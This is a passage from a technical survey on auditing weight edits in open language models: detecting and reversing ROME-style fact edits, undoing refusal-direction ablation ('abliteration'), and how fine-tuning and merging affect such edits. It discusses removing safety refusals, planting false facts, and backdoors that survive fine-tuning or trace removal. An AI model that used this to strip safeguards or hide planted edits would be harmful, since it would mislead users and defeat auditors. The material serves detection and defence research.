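Neither the shared null direction nor the scanner helps find a fact edit. Youssef and colleagues have approached fact edits in two ways. In their earlier paper, *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), they tried to determine whether a model's answer to a given question came from its original training or from a later edit.

The idea is that an edited model tends to assign too high a probability to its new answer. After a ROME edit, the probabilities of the most likely next tokens were noticeably higher for edited facts than for unedited ones. The researchers edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with four methods. For each fact, they recorded the last-layer activation at the final token of the question and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. They then trained a simple classifier on 126 facts, half of them edited.

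The classifier's F1 score combines the share of flagged facts that had been edited with the share of edited facts that it flagged. It scored between 91% and 98% on ROME edits, between 74% and 89% on MEMIT edits, and between 54% and 81% on edits from two methods that train a separate network to compute the weight change. The same classifier trained on a model without edits scored between 46% and 50%, as expected.

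An auditor needs examples of edited facts to train the classifier. Someone who edits a model in secret won't supply them, but the auditor can make some by editing a related model. A classifier trained on edits to the original GPT-2 XL scored 95% on ROME edits to an instruction-tuned version, almost the same as its score on edits to the original.

Two other requirements are harder to meet. The auditor must know which editing method to expect and already have a list of facts to check. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of unedited facts, checking a list of 100,000 to find a single edit produces about 1,000 false alarms, so the method is better suited to someone who already doubts a particular answer.

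### Reading the planted answer from the weights

EditScope, from the group's later paper, does not need a list. It is designed to produce the planted answer from the edited matrix alone, without being given a question.

The method treats the matrix as the input. Youssef and colleagues made many edited versions of one MLP output matrix, each with a different false fact. They put each version into the model, fed the model the same five meaningless tokens, and trained the other weights in one layer until the model responded with that version's false answer. Because the tokens never change, only differences between the matrices can change the model's answer. After training, they put in a matrix with an unknown edit and read the model's response.

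They trained on 600 edited matrices covering 20 relations, such as a person's citizenship or a company's headquarters. They then tested the method on new edits, 300 from the same relations and 330 from 11 relations that it had not met in training. For ROME edits, it gave the right answer this often:

| Model | Familiar relations | Unseen relations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% |
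| Llama-3 8B | 96.5% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 87.5% |

Results for other editing methods vary much more. For MEMIT edits to familiar relations, accuracy was 91% on Qwen2.5 7B and 66% on Mistral 7B. For AlphaEdit, it was below 3% on both models tested. Youssef and colleagues think that ROME makes the new answer overly prominent in the matrix and that AlphaEdit doesn't. So EditScope depends on this excess prominence, which better editing methods may avoid.

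Even when EditScope's result is correct, it gives only part of the edited fact. If it returns "Glasgow", the auditor doesn't know whose headquarters the edit moved there, or even that the edit concerned a headquarters. A separate classifier guesses the relation from 30 options. It was right 65% of the time on GPT-2 XL and 27% on Llama-3 8B, compared with about 3% by chance. To find the subject, the auditor would have to search by asking the model questions.

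Using EditScope also requires knowing the editing method and which matrix to read. Because it was trained only on edited matrices, it gives an answer even for an unedited one. A more serious problem is that every training matrix is the model's original matrix plus one edit. Anyone who can make 600 of these already has the original and could find the edit by subtraction. EditScope would then be useful for interpreting the difference. An auditor without the original could make the training edits on the suspect checkpoint instead, but each training matrix would then contain two edits, and the accuracies above don't cover that case.

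The same paper has two tests for whether a matrix has been edited at all, which take less compute and require no training. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a ROME edit moves most rows of the matrix in the same direction, so they become far more similar to each other than the rows in other layers' matrices. In Llama-3 8B, about half the rows move in each direction, and this increase in similarity disappears.

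The other test deletes the largest components of the matrix's singular value decomposition, one after another, and counts how many different continuations the model gives to the same short piece of Wikipedia text. Deleting these components can also undo some edits. Over 16 versions of the matrix, averaged across many edits, GPT-J gave 2.46 different continuations if the matrix was edited and 1.37 if it wasn't. For Llama-3 8B the figures were 1.84 and 1.36, a gap small enough that a judgment about a single matrix would be unreliable.

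### Edited, unguarded or unsafe

Three claims each need their own evidence: that somebody edited the weights, that the model has lost its safeguards, and that the model is dangerous. It is easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for the next.

A mark in the weights is evidence only that someone edited the model, whether or not the edit was harmful. The null direction is one example of a harmless edit, and a corrected fact is another. A company that uses ROME to update the name of a head of government leaves the same kind of trace as someone planting a lie. A safeguard can also be missing from weights that nobody has edited since release. Messenger's two base models complied with 75% and 88% of the harmful requests because they never had safety training. Mistral's official model complied with nearly all of them.

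Missing refusals don't establish unsafe behaviour either. Hurtado points out that the labels in that study show whether a model refuses, and that refusal and harmlessness are separate properties. A small model that never refuses may give useless instructions, and someone has to read its answers to find out. A model that does refuse can still do harm, for example by repeating a planted falsehood. Huang and colleagues showed that an edit can weaken refusals on one subject while leaving most others in place, so a good score on a general refusal test doesn't show that every safeguard is present.

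A model's behaviour can also change without any change to its weights. A downloaded model comes with other files, including a chat template, which determines how the user's message is formatted before the model receives it. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared abliterated models with their originals and found that one, a version of Gemma 4, had a template that garbled the prompts. The template alone could have caused some of the differences in its answers, so the researchers discarded the run and repeated it with the same edited weights and the original's template.

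## Whether an edit can be undone

Undoing an edit can mean recovering the exact original weights. It can also mean making the model give its original outputs again, even though its weights still differ from the original ones. Or it can mean getting the old behaviour back in another way, such as with a different prompt, while the edit stays in the weights. Success in one sense doesn't guarantee success in another.

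Anyone with the original weights file can easily undo any edit by loading that file and discarding the edited copy. Undoing an edit is hard when the original is private, deleted or unknown.

### Recovering the weights

A partial removal of strength a, with a below 1, leaves each writing matrix with a fraction 1 − a of its component along r. Dividing that component by 1 − a restores it. In matrix form,

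W = (I + (a/(1−a)) r rᵀ) W'

To check this, write b for the fraction a/(1−a) and multiply the repair by the edit:

(I + b r rᵀ)(I − a r rᵀ) = I + (b − a − ab) r rᵀ

The bracket is zero when b(1 − a) = a, which is how b was chosen. In the running example, with r = (0.6, 0.8) and W the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 2, half removal gives

W' = [[0.82, −0.48], [−0.24, 1.36]]

Here b is 1, and adding r rᵀW' = [[0.18, 0.48], [0.24, 0.64]] restores the entries 1 and 2 exactly. Replacing a with −a gives the formula for undoing an amplification.

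Partial removal is realistic, since *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) defines abliteration with an adjustable strength. But the formula requires knowing both r and a, and a can't be determined from the checkpoint alone. Someone who assumes a is 0.8 when it is really 0.5 ends up with a component 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times the original. Some variants also change the norms of a matrix's rows, as *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* notes, and the repair has to reverse that scaling first.

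Rounding also limits how well an edit can be undone, because the repair divides any rounding error along r by 1 − a. If the errors in a 4-bit copy are a tenth the size of the weights, undoing a 90% removal multiplies the error along r by ten, making it about as large as the component being restored.

### Why full removal has no inverse

At a = 1 the formula divides by zero. Full removal deletes the row rᵀW from each matrix, and different originals can lose different rows and end up identical. The matrix [[1.6, 0.6], [0.8, 2.8]] differs from the W of the example only in what it writes along r. Removing r turns both into

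[[0.64, −0.96], [−0.48, 0.72]]

so no calculation on this result can tell which of them it came from.

For Llama-3 8B, the deleted rows contain about 718,000 numbers, which take up 1.4 megabytes at 16-bit precision, compared with 16 gigabytes for the whole model. An editor who kept r and those rows could restore each matrix by adding r(rᵀW) back. Nobody can work out the rows from the edited file alone.

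Amplifying r afterwards doesn't undo the edit. The amplified matrix is W' + a r rᵀW', which equals W' for every a because rᵀW' is zero. Activation addition can restore a component along r, but it adds the same amount on every prompt. The original model wrote a lot along r for harmful requests and little for harmless ones, and the deleted rows held part of the rule for telling them apart.

Anyone who knows the update can undo a fact edit by subtracting the matrix that the editor added. Knowing only which fact changed is not enough. The ROME update is (v − Wk)gᵀ, where g is C⁻¹k scaled so that gᵀk = 1. An auditor who knows the method and the subject can recompute k and C from the edited model, because both depend on the inputs to W, which the edit doesn't change. The auditor can then compute the new value, v = W'k, where W' is the edited matrix, but still lacks the old value, Wk. In the earlier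 example, where k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 3), every original of the form [[p, 0], [q, 1]] becomes [[0, 0], [3, 1]], whatever p and q were.

### Recovering the outputs

Even if the original weights are lost, a rough repair may restore most of the answers. In the paper that introduced EditScope, Youssef and colleagues tried this without the original matrix or any information about the planted fact. They reasoned that a ROME edit must be unusually strong to override the old answer, so it should dominate the largest components of the edited matrix's singular value decomposition. They removed those components and called the result a bottom-rank approximation.

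They tested 310 single edits per model, deleting between one and 15 pieces. An output counted as restored if the model's next token matched the original model's. The table gives the results for the number of pieces that worked best on each model. Divergence measures how far the next-token probabilities are from the original model's, with 0 meaning identical.

| Model | Original output restored | Planted answer remains | Divergence before and after |
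|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 94.5% | 1.3% | 6.04 → 0.01 |
| GPT-J | 80.0% | 2.3% | 11.57 → 0.22 |
| Llama-3 8B | 80.0% | 6.5% | 10.07 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.9% | 26.1% | 8.99 → 1.61 |

The differences between models are consistent with this reasoning. In GPT-2 XL, the rows of the strongest piece pointed in almost the same direction as the rows of the edit (cosine 0.98), and deleting that piece alone restored 87% of outputs. In Llama-3 8B, the cosine was only 0.20 and the edit was spread over several pieces. Deleting one piece restored only 5% of outputs.

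On GPT-J and Llama-3 8B, more than a tenth of the outputs matched neither the planted answer nor the original one. The algebra explains why removing an edit is easier than restoring what it replaced. Let p be the unit input direction of the strongest piece. Deleting that piece turns W' into W'(I − ppᵀ). If the edit is strong enough, p lies almost along g, so the edit disappears and what remains is close to W(I − ppᵀ). For the edited subject, this matrix writes

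Wk − (pᵀk) Wp

which is the old value minus whatever W did with the part of k along p. Suppose W is the identity, k = (1, 1), and the first entry of the input is usually ten times as large as the second, as in an earlier example. The old value was (1, 1), and the repaired matrix writes about (0.99, −0.01). The planted answer is gone, but so is half of the old value, and other layers have to make up for it.

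Edits can often be undone, according to *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026). Holmov and colleagues trained a mask, a fixed list of entries in the edited matrix to set to zero, on many edits and then applied it to edits not used in training. Zeroing between 4.5% and 15.3% of the entries made the model prefer the old answer in 68% to 82% of these new cases. They conclude that an edit mostly suppresses the old fact, writing a signal so strong that attention in later layers concentrates on it and passes over the original information. This is compatible with the loss of Wk, because a model can store a fact in more than one place. Training the mask requires the original model's answers, so someone without that model would need a mask made by someone else.

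Some failures in the reversal experiment were harmless. For example, the test counts "footballer" as wrong if the original model wrote "soccer player". Other failures were new errors. When asked about the citizenship of the singer Doug Paisley, the original Llama-3 8B answered Canada, the edited model answered Belgium, and the model after the reversal answered the United States.

### What the operation costs

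Deleting the largest pieces of a matrix also deletes something the original model used. Youssef and colleagues tested for this damage in Llama-3 8B on six standard language tasks, and the reversed models did about as well as the edited ones. That is reassuring, but the test did not compare the reversed models with the original, and it covered only one model and one editing method.

The mask experiments include the original model as a baseline and report perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. On GPT-2 XL, ROME edits raised perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. On a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, 1,000 MEMIT edits raised it from 9.5 to 10.8, and the mask raised it further to 12.5. So a reversal can repair damage from an edit or add to it, depending on how much damage the edit did.

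Edits that stand out less are also harder to reverse. Reversing single MEMIT edits restored at most 55% of outputs on Qwen2.5 7B and 75% on Mistral 7B. AlphaEdit seems to keep its changes out of the largest pieces, probably because of its projection. On Llama-3 8B, the best reversal of its edits deleted 2,162 pieces from each edited matrix, more than half of the total, and restored 64% of outputs. The six-task test covered only ROME edits with 15 pieces deleted, so it doesn't show what a model can still do after losing 2,162.

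### Reversing some edits and keeping others

A checkpoint may contain corrections as well as falsehoods, and deleting whole pieces removes both. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (September 2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues tried to reverse only chosen edits. They assume that each edit occupies a few entries of the strongest singular vectors, so they shrink individual entries. An optimiser sets how much to shrink each one. Since the original model is unavailable, they use the answers the model gives after whole pieces are deleted as the optimiser's target.

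In the main experiment, they made 100 edits and reversed 50 of them together. They compared their method with the cruder deletion and with editing the 50 facts again, using AlphaEdit and the same target answers. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of the 50 facts chosen for reversal on which the model's next token matched the original model's. The second is the share of the other 50 on which it still matched the edited model's. All edits are ROME edits on one standard dataset.

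| Method | GPT-2 XL | Mistral 7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting whole pieces | 95% / 21% | 84% / 31% | 79% / 31% |
| Editing the facts again | 85% / 85% | 81% / 94% | 76% / 91% |
| Selective shrinking | 96% / 74% | 84% / 90% | 76% / 84% |

Selective shrinking keeps far more of the other edits than deletion does, but its advantage over a second round of editing is less clear. Re-editing kept more of them on all three models on the first dataset, but on a second dataset selective shrinking kept 77% on GPT-2 XL, compared with 47% for re-editing.

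The first figures also overstate how well every method works, because the questions were rewordings of the prompts used to make the edits. Even before any reversal, the edited models' answers to these questions matched the original model's for between 21% and 31% of the chosen facts. When Jiang and colleagues used the exact wording of the edits, selective shrinking restored 59% of the answers on GPT-2 XL, 49% on Mistral 7B and 46% on Llama-3 8B, up from 5% or less. A reversal can therefore look nearly complete when tested with one phrasing while the model still gives the planted answer to another.

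The method got worse with 1,000 edits. For MEMIT edits on Llama-3 8B, it restored 30% of the 50 chosen facts and kept 28% of the rest, down from 59% and 55% with 100 edits. It did better on GPT-2 XL, where the figures for AlphaEdit edits were 80% and 76%. Jiang and colleagues think that edits overlap more as their number grows. They report results only for 100 and 1,000 edits, so the decline could begin anywhere in between.

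### Recovering the behaviour with the edit still in place

Whoever runs the model can also bring back old behaviour with a system prompt, without changing the weights. In the refusal experiments, the orthogonalised Llama-2 7B again declined most harmful requests when given its default system prompt. However, anyone else with the file can run the model without that prompt.

In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained a single prefix, a short sequence of vectors placed before every question, to make models with edited facts give the answers they gave before the edit. On facts not used to train it, the prefix restored the original model's top prediction in 80% of cases, averaged over three models and five editing methods. A prefix made of ordinary text, which would require only query access, did so in 49%.

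These figures are good evidence that the old answer can still be recovered after an edit passes the usual tests, but weaker evidence that the old knowledge is still intact inside the model, as Baser and colleagues caution. The same kind of prefix also raised the share of facts that unedited models recalled from 35.8% to 55.1%, so part of its effect may be to improve recall in general. Training the prefix also used the unedited model, which makes the method more useful to a developer checking whether an edit removed something than to an outsider who has only a suspect file.

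Further training can bring old behaviour back too, but it does so by learning new weights, and the deleted rows stay lost.

### A suspect checkpoint with no original

Someone who downloads a suspect checkpoint and can't find the original would have to try to reverse any edit without it. If the edit was a full ablation, the methods for reversing fact edits are unlikely to help, because they work by removing something excessive from the weights, whereas ablation has already removed something that would need to be restored.

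To undo a fact edit, the recipient would have to guess which matrices it changed and how many pieces to delete. The best number ranged from one to more than two thousand, depending on the model and the editing method. Youssef and colleagues found it by comparing each result with the original model's outputs, which a recipient without the original cannot do. For selective reversal, the recipient must also know which facts to reverse. If the checkpoint has no planted facts, deleting pieces can still change some of its answers, as it did for the unedited matrices in the detection test described earlier.

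A blind reversal may still help the recipient decide which answers to check. The recipient could ask the checkpoint the same list of important questions before and after deleting the largest pieces, and look up the correct answer wherever the two versions disagree. A disagreement doesn't show which version is right, or that anyone planted anything. As with ordinary testing, the recipient can find the edit only if the list covers the edited fact.

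The recipient should treat the reversed model as a new derivative, not as the original restored. Its weights match no published hash, and it may have lost corrections that the model's maker added. Anyone who wants to rely on it has to test it as they would any other unknown model.

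## What later fine-tuning does to an edit

Many people who download an open-weight model train it further on their own data. If the model contains an edit, this training can affect the edited weights, the edited behaviour, or both. Glass and colleagues measured the two separately and found that a behaviour can largely return while the change to the weights stays almost intact.

### Refusal and brevity after more training

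The study used five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In one copy of each, it ablated refusal, removing the direction completely from the three Llama models and partially, with a strength that varied by layer, from Qwen3 and SOLAR. In another copy, it amplified brevity. It then trained all the weights of each edited copy in one of two ways.

The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. It used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers. Glass and colleagues estimate that about 0.1% of the collection consists of refusals, which would be roughly 260 of these examples. The second was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model answers a set of prompts, a separate reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Neither kind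 of training was designed to counter the edits, but both put some pressure on the models to refuse harmful requests.

The table shows how many of 100 harmful prompts each model refused, as judged by another language model.

| Model | Original | After the edit | Edit, then supervised fine-tuning | Edit, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
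| Llama-3 8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |
| Mean | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |

To express how much of an edit's effect remains, Glass and colleagues define

preservation = (original − fine-tuned) / (original − edited)

where each term is a refusal rate or, for brevity, an average answer length. A value of 1 means that the whole effect remains, and 0 means that the model is back to its original behaviour. For Llama-3 8B after supervised fine-tuning, preservation is (98 − 45)/(98 − 4), or 0.56. The average for refusal was 0.31 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.98 after RLHF.

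Brevity held up better. The edit had cut the average answer from 107.8 tokens to 60.7, and later training changed that to 68.6 with supervised fine-tuning and 59.4 with RLHF. The average after supervised fine-tuning combines very different results. The three Llama models stayed at least as brief as the edit had made them, SOLAR returned to its original length, and Qwen3 went most of the way back. Qwen3's answers were short to begin with, so its low preservation of 0.29 reflects a change of only about 10 tokens.

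Qwen3 and SOLAR also regained the most refusal. The models seem to differ in how much of an edit survives fine-tuning, because all five received the same kind of brevity edit and the same two reverted. Qwen3 and SOLAR had received the partial version of the refusal edit, which may wear off faster, but that would not explain the brevity result. Five models are too few to tell why they differ.

### The control runs

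Training can change a behaviour even without an edit, so Glass and colleagues also trained the unedited models for two of the four combinations: refusal with supervised fine-tuning, and brevity with RLHF.

In the brevity control, RLHF shortened the unedited models' answers only to 95.9 tokens on average, compared with 59.4 for the edited models, so the edit accounts for most of the difference.

The refusal control is harder to interpret. Supervised fine-tuning raised the unedited models' average refusal rate from 90% to 94%, and Glass and colleagues take this small change as confirmation that the training reversed the edit's effect and did not simply make every model refuse more. But four of the five models already refused at least 96% of the prompts, so their rates could hardly rise. SOLAR, the only one with room for an increase, rose from 60% to 79%. Some of the refusals in the edited models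 may therefore be newly learned from the OpenOrca examples. The edit also still had some effect on SOLAR after fine-tuning. The edited model's final rate in the table, 62%, is slightly above its original rate but 17 points below that of the unedited model after the same training.

The table is not enough to show that RLHF undoes less of an edit than supervised fine-tuning does, because the two used different data and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was ten times higher for supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning also trains the model directly on refusals in OpenOrca. In RLHF, the reward model scores only answers that the edited model writes, and a model that rarely refuses produces few refusals to reward. For these reasons, Glass and colleagues make no formal comparison. They also did not vary the number of refusals in the data, so nobody knows how few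 would restore refusal.

### What happened to the edited weights

Let W be an original writing matrix, W' the edited one and W″ the edited one after further training. Glass and colleagues measure how much of the component along r has come back with

recovery = (‖rᵀW″‖ − ‖rᵀW'‖) / (‖rᵀW‖ − ‖rᵀW'‖)

which is 0 if the matrix still writes along r as the editor left it and 1 if it writes along r as strongly as the original did. Recovery never exceeded 2% in any of the 20 runs. It was about 1% on average in the refusal models after supervised fine-tuning, even though those models had regained 69% of the lost behaviour.

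Recovery compares only lengths, so it can't tell whether training restored the deleted row or put a different one in its place. A second measure can. Write E = W' − W for the edit and U = W″ − W' for the later training. Then

reversal = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

where ⟨U, E⟩ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds the results. Reversal is 1 if training exactly cancels the edit. The highest value in any run was 0.79%, for SOLAR after supervised fine-tuning of the refusal edit, and the average was 0.09%.

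The two-by-two example from earlier shows how recovery and reversal differ. With r = (0.6, 0.8), the original matrix has rᵀW = (0.6, 1.6), and full removal sets this row to zero. Suppose further training changes it to (0.032, −0.012). The new row is 2% as long as the original, so recovery is 2%. Reversal is zero because the two rows are at right angles (0.6 × 0.032 − 1.6 × 0.012 = 0). The matrix writes a little along r again, but in response to a different input direction from the original one.

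Something close to this happened in the real models. Training changed what the matrices write along r about 2.9 times as much as what they write along a random direction. But in the fully ablated models, the cosine between the new row and the deleted one averaged only 0.071.

These measurements cover the output matrices of the attention parts and MLPs, but not the token embeddings or the matrices that read from the residual stream. Changes in the reading matrices could well contribute to the return of refusal.

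### How refusal might return

Glass and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works around the edit. This is a reasonable inference from the numbers, but they did not examine how it happens. Training might reconnect parts of the old refusal mechanism that don't depend on r, or build a new mechanism. The earlier finding that Gemma 2 2B has several directions that control refusal makes the first possibility plausible, because removing one would leave the others for training to strengthen.

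Two studies of much smaller models bear on the question indirectly. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) found that when small models learned to refuse a task, the refusal relied on the components that had mattered most for doing the task. Those models were learning to refuse for the first time, though, and had no earlier refusal mechanism removed. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), researchers deleted the neurons that responded most to location names, and when they retrained the model, other neurons took over the concept, including some in earlier layers. This is a good analogy for refusal returning by another route, but not evidence that refusal does so.

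Glass and colleagues also expect that r no longer controls the refusals that return, so ablating it again would not remove them. They did not test this. If they are right, an auditor who uses the original model's direction to look for refusal in a fine-tuned derivative could miss it, and should re-estimate the direction from the derivative's own activations.

### Fact edits

Fine-tuning can also weaken fact edits, and the size of the effect varies widely between settings. Cheng and colleagues tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of training. For the main results, they trained the edited models on multiple-choice commonsense questions unrelated to the edited facts.

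On zsRE, a standard dataset, an edit counts as successful only if the model produces the new answer. The share of successful edits fell by an average of 38.1% after full fine-tuning, 28.7% after LoRA and 29.9% after DoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains the size and direction of the weights separately. These averages cover GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, edited with MEMIT or AlphaEdit. The gap between LoRA and DoRA is unreliable because the two columns appear to have been swapped between the detailed results and the averages.

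Edit loss varied so much between models that the overall averages are a poor guide to any single one. Full fine-tuning removed 4.5% of the edits in GPT-J, 35.4% in GPT-2 XL and 74.4% in Llama 2. The GPT-2 XL figure itself averages very different results across editing methods. Full fine-tuning removed none of that model's MEMIT edits but between 65% and 81% of its AlphaEdit edits. On GPT-J, the adapters removed more edits than full fine-tuning did. An auditor therefore can't estimate how many edits a derivative has kept from the type of training alone.

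AlphaEdit was usually more fragile than MEMIT. With 100 edits on Llama 2, LoRA training lowered the success rate from 86.0% to 76.3% for MEMIT and from 93.3% to 58.0% for AlphaEdit. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because AlphaEdit uses the null space, the input directions that existing knowledge hardly uses. They argue that training can overwrite those directions without penalty because the model's ordinary outputs don't depend on them.

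This explanation is incomplete. Training builds its changes to a matrix from the inputs the matrix receives. If ordinary inputs have almost no component in the null space, those changes barely affect how the matrix responds to inputs in that space. Training would then have little tendency to overwrite the edit, even though doing so would carry no penalty.

Training may also change the input that reaches the edited matrix. In the earlier ROME example, the edit had full strength on the key (1, 0) but half strength on (0.5, 1). If training the earlier layers shifts the subject's key from the first vector to the second, the edit loses half its strength even though the edited matrix hasn't changed.

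An experiment by Cheng and colleagues is consistent with this. They made 100 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2 and then trained only the layers that contained no edits. The share of facts for which the model preferred the new answer fell from 96% to 72%. With 1,000 edits, it fell from 100% to 60%. The edited matrices had not changed, so the loss must have come from changes in other layers.

They also report that training only some of the layers, whether edited or not, erases more edits than training all of them. That result is less certain because training all layers in this experiment left the success rate at 98% with 100 edits, whereas in their main results the same model, dataset and editing method ended between 48% and 66%.

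### Edited facts compared with original ones

Fine-tuning can also make a model forget things it learned in its original training, so edits may be no more fragile than other knowledge. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared how well the two survive fine-tuning. For each model, they chose 50 facts to edit and 100 others to leave alone. Before editing, the model answered all of them correctly, with a clear margin over the next answer. They removed text from the fine-tuning data if it shared important words with these facts, so that fine-tuning would neither contradict the edits nor reinforce the original knowledge.

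After supervised fine-tuning, Llama-3 8B gave this share of the expected answers:

| Editing method | Edited facts | Original facts |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer on the new fact | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN, which trains a separate network to compute the change | 81.5% | 81.7% |

The comparison makes MALMEN look better than it should. Its edited facts started at 100% and lost almost a fifth during fine-tuning. The original facts had already dropped to about 80% when the researchers made the edits, and further training hardly affected them. For ROME, the difference is too large for this to matter.

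Later fine-tuning can erase an edit even if the model gave the new answer a high probability right after the edit. In GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, the new answers had an average probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for original facts, yet the new answers disappeared faster. In one case, Wen and Zhang edited the model to name Apple instead of Microsoft as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. The model gave "Apple" a probability of 0.992 after the edit. After two passes of fine-tuning on unrelated web text, its three most likely answers were Intel, Nokia and Google.

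As in this example, a model that loses an edit usually does not return to its original answer. Wen and Zhang found that the model tended to produce a related but wrong term instead. Cheng and colleagues saw similar cases. One model placed the engraver Laurent Cars in Paris before an edit, in Philadelphia after it, and in London after fine-tuning. A wrong answer in a derivative model may therefore be left over from an edit, even if nobody planted that particular answer.

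Wen and Zhang protected the edits by limiting which layers they trained. When they edited an early layer of GPT-2 XL and then trained only the layers after the 40th of 48, the edited facts survived as well as the original ones. This fits the explanation based on changed keys, because training later layers can't alter the input to an earlier one.

Wen and Zhang's results also complicate Glass and colleagues' account. In the refusal experiment, an edit lost its effect where the training data opposed it. They removed the opposing data, but most of the ROME edits still failed. Directly opposing data can weaken an edit, but evidently an edit can also fail without it.

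Some edits are much more durable. *BadEdit* (Li, Li et al., 2024) used model editing to insert hidden behaviours that respond to a trigger, and these largely survived fine-tuning on clean data.

### A trace without an effect

An edit may still be detectable in a derivative when it no longer has much effect on the model's behaviour. After supervised fine-tuning, the three Llama models in the refusal experiment refused 45% to 63% of harmful prompts, but their edited matrices still wrote almost nothing along r, so the tests described earlier should still detect the edit. The component along r recovered to at most 2% of its usual size, less than the roughly 10% that 4-bit quantisation can leave.

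The weight difference from the original should also remain distinctive. In these runs, training changed what a matrix writes along a typical direction by roughly 0.85% of its original size. For a square matrix with 4,000 rows, the formula used earlier for rounding errors gives the edit's share of the squared difference as

1 / (1 + 4,000 × 0.0085²) ≈ 0.78

That is far above the shares Altaf measured for ordinary fine-tuning, so an edit this strong would stand out even after training on a quarter of a million examples. The figure is an estimate from averages, and longer training or a higher learning rate would lower it.

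Such a trace therefore doesn't show whether the derivative refuses harmful requests today. A derivative that refuses most of them may still descend from an abliterated model. The restored refusals may also cover different requests from those the original model refused, which an overall refusal rate would not reveal.

A backdoor can also keep working after its detectable traces are removed from the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* restored the original values of all the weights in which its method had found traces of the trigger, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The traces reliably indicated the backdoor, but the backdoor did not depend on those weights.

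### An edit that the maker never knew of

Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model starts with any edits already in its weights. If the training resembles the RLHF runs in the refusal experiment, the new model will keep almost all of the edit's effect. Its maker could then publish a model that refuses almost nothing because of the inherited edit, and readers could not find that cause in even a complete and accurate description of the new training data.

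The maker may have no reliable way to learn about the edit, because a model's stated parent is only what its uploader entered. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) points out that this entry can be wrong or missing even if no one lies, since an uploader may forget to fill it in or a third party may upload the file again without it.

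The longer the chain of derivatives, the more chances there are for this to happen. In the Hugging Face sample studied by *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025), 42.8% of the models used as bases for others were themselves fine-tuned from another model. Most chains were one or two generations long, but the longest had 40. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that 7% of downloads go to models that have been through at least two rounds of derivation.

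Many edited models are available for further fine-tuning. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models uploaded to Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges. Some were made with abliteration and others by training the model to comply. The count relied largely on keyword searches, so it mostly covers models whose names or descriptions mention the change. The number of undeclared edits is unknown, as is the number of derivatives that inherited one.

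Ogawa and colleagues offer a partial remedy. Fine-tuning makes a model better at predicting its training examples, and the model's descendants keep some of that advantage. Their method compares how well each model in a family predicts each set of examples to work out which model came from which. It identified the correct parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% or less by guessing. To get that accuracy, the auditor needs the actual training examples and every model in the family. An edit made directly to the weights has no training examples, so the method may not be able to work out where an edited checkpoint belongs in the family.

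*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a model trained on a steered model's outputs can learn the steering direction from them, so the direction can pass to another model without copied weights.

Testing the parent model is not enough to predict how a derivative will behave, even for declared edits. Cheng and colleagues found edits that failed at first and began to work after fine-tuning. In one case, an editor tried to change the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model answered "United States", which a tester might have dismissed as a mistake. After fine-tuning on unrelated data, it answered "English". Cheng and colleagues think that other edits in the same batch had interfered with this one, and that fine-tuning removed the interference.

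## Combining edits with merges, adapters and other edits

People often modify an open model more than once. One person may abliterate it, another may merge it with a different model, and a third may publish a 4-bit copy of the result. Two changes are composable if, when applied together, each keeps its effect and no new effect appears. This definition adapts one from *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien et al., 2024), which requires that an intervention not interfere with the success of earlier or later ones. Algebra can partly determine whether two changes to weight matrices are composable.

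### Removing two directions

Let P₁ = I − r₁r₁ᵀ and P₂ = I − r₂r₂ᵀ. Removing r₁ and then r₂ gives P₂P₁W, and the other order gives P₁P₂W. If c = r₁ᵀr₂ is the cosine between the directions, multiplying out gives

P₂P₁ − P₁P₂ = c (r₂r₁ᵀ − r₁r₂ᵀ)

This is zero only if the directions are at right angles (c = 0) or parallel (r₂ = ±r₁), so the order matters in every other case.

Take r₁ = (1, 0), r₂ = (1, 1)/√2 and let W be the identity matrix. The two orders give

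r₁, then r₂: [[0, 0], [0, 1]], then [[0, −0.5], [0, 0.5]]

r₂, then r₁: [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]], then [[0, 0], [−0.5, 0.5]]

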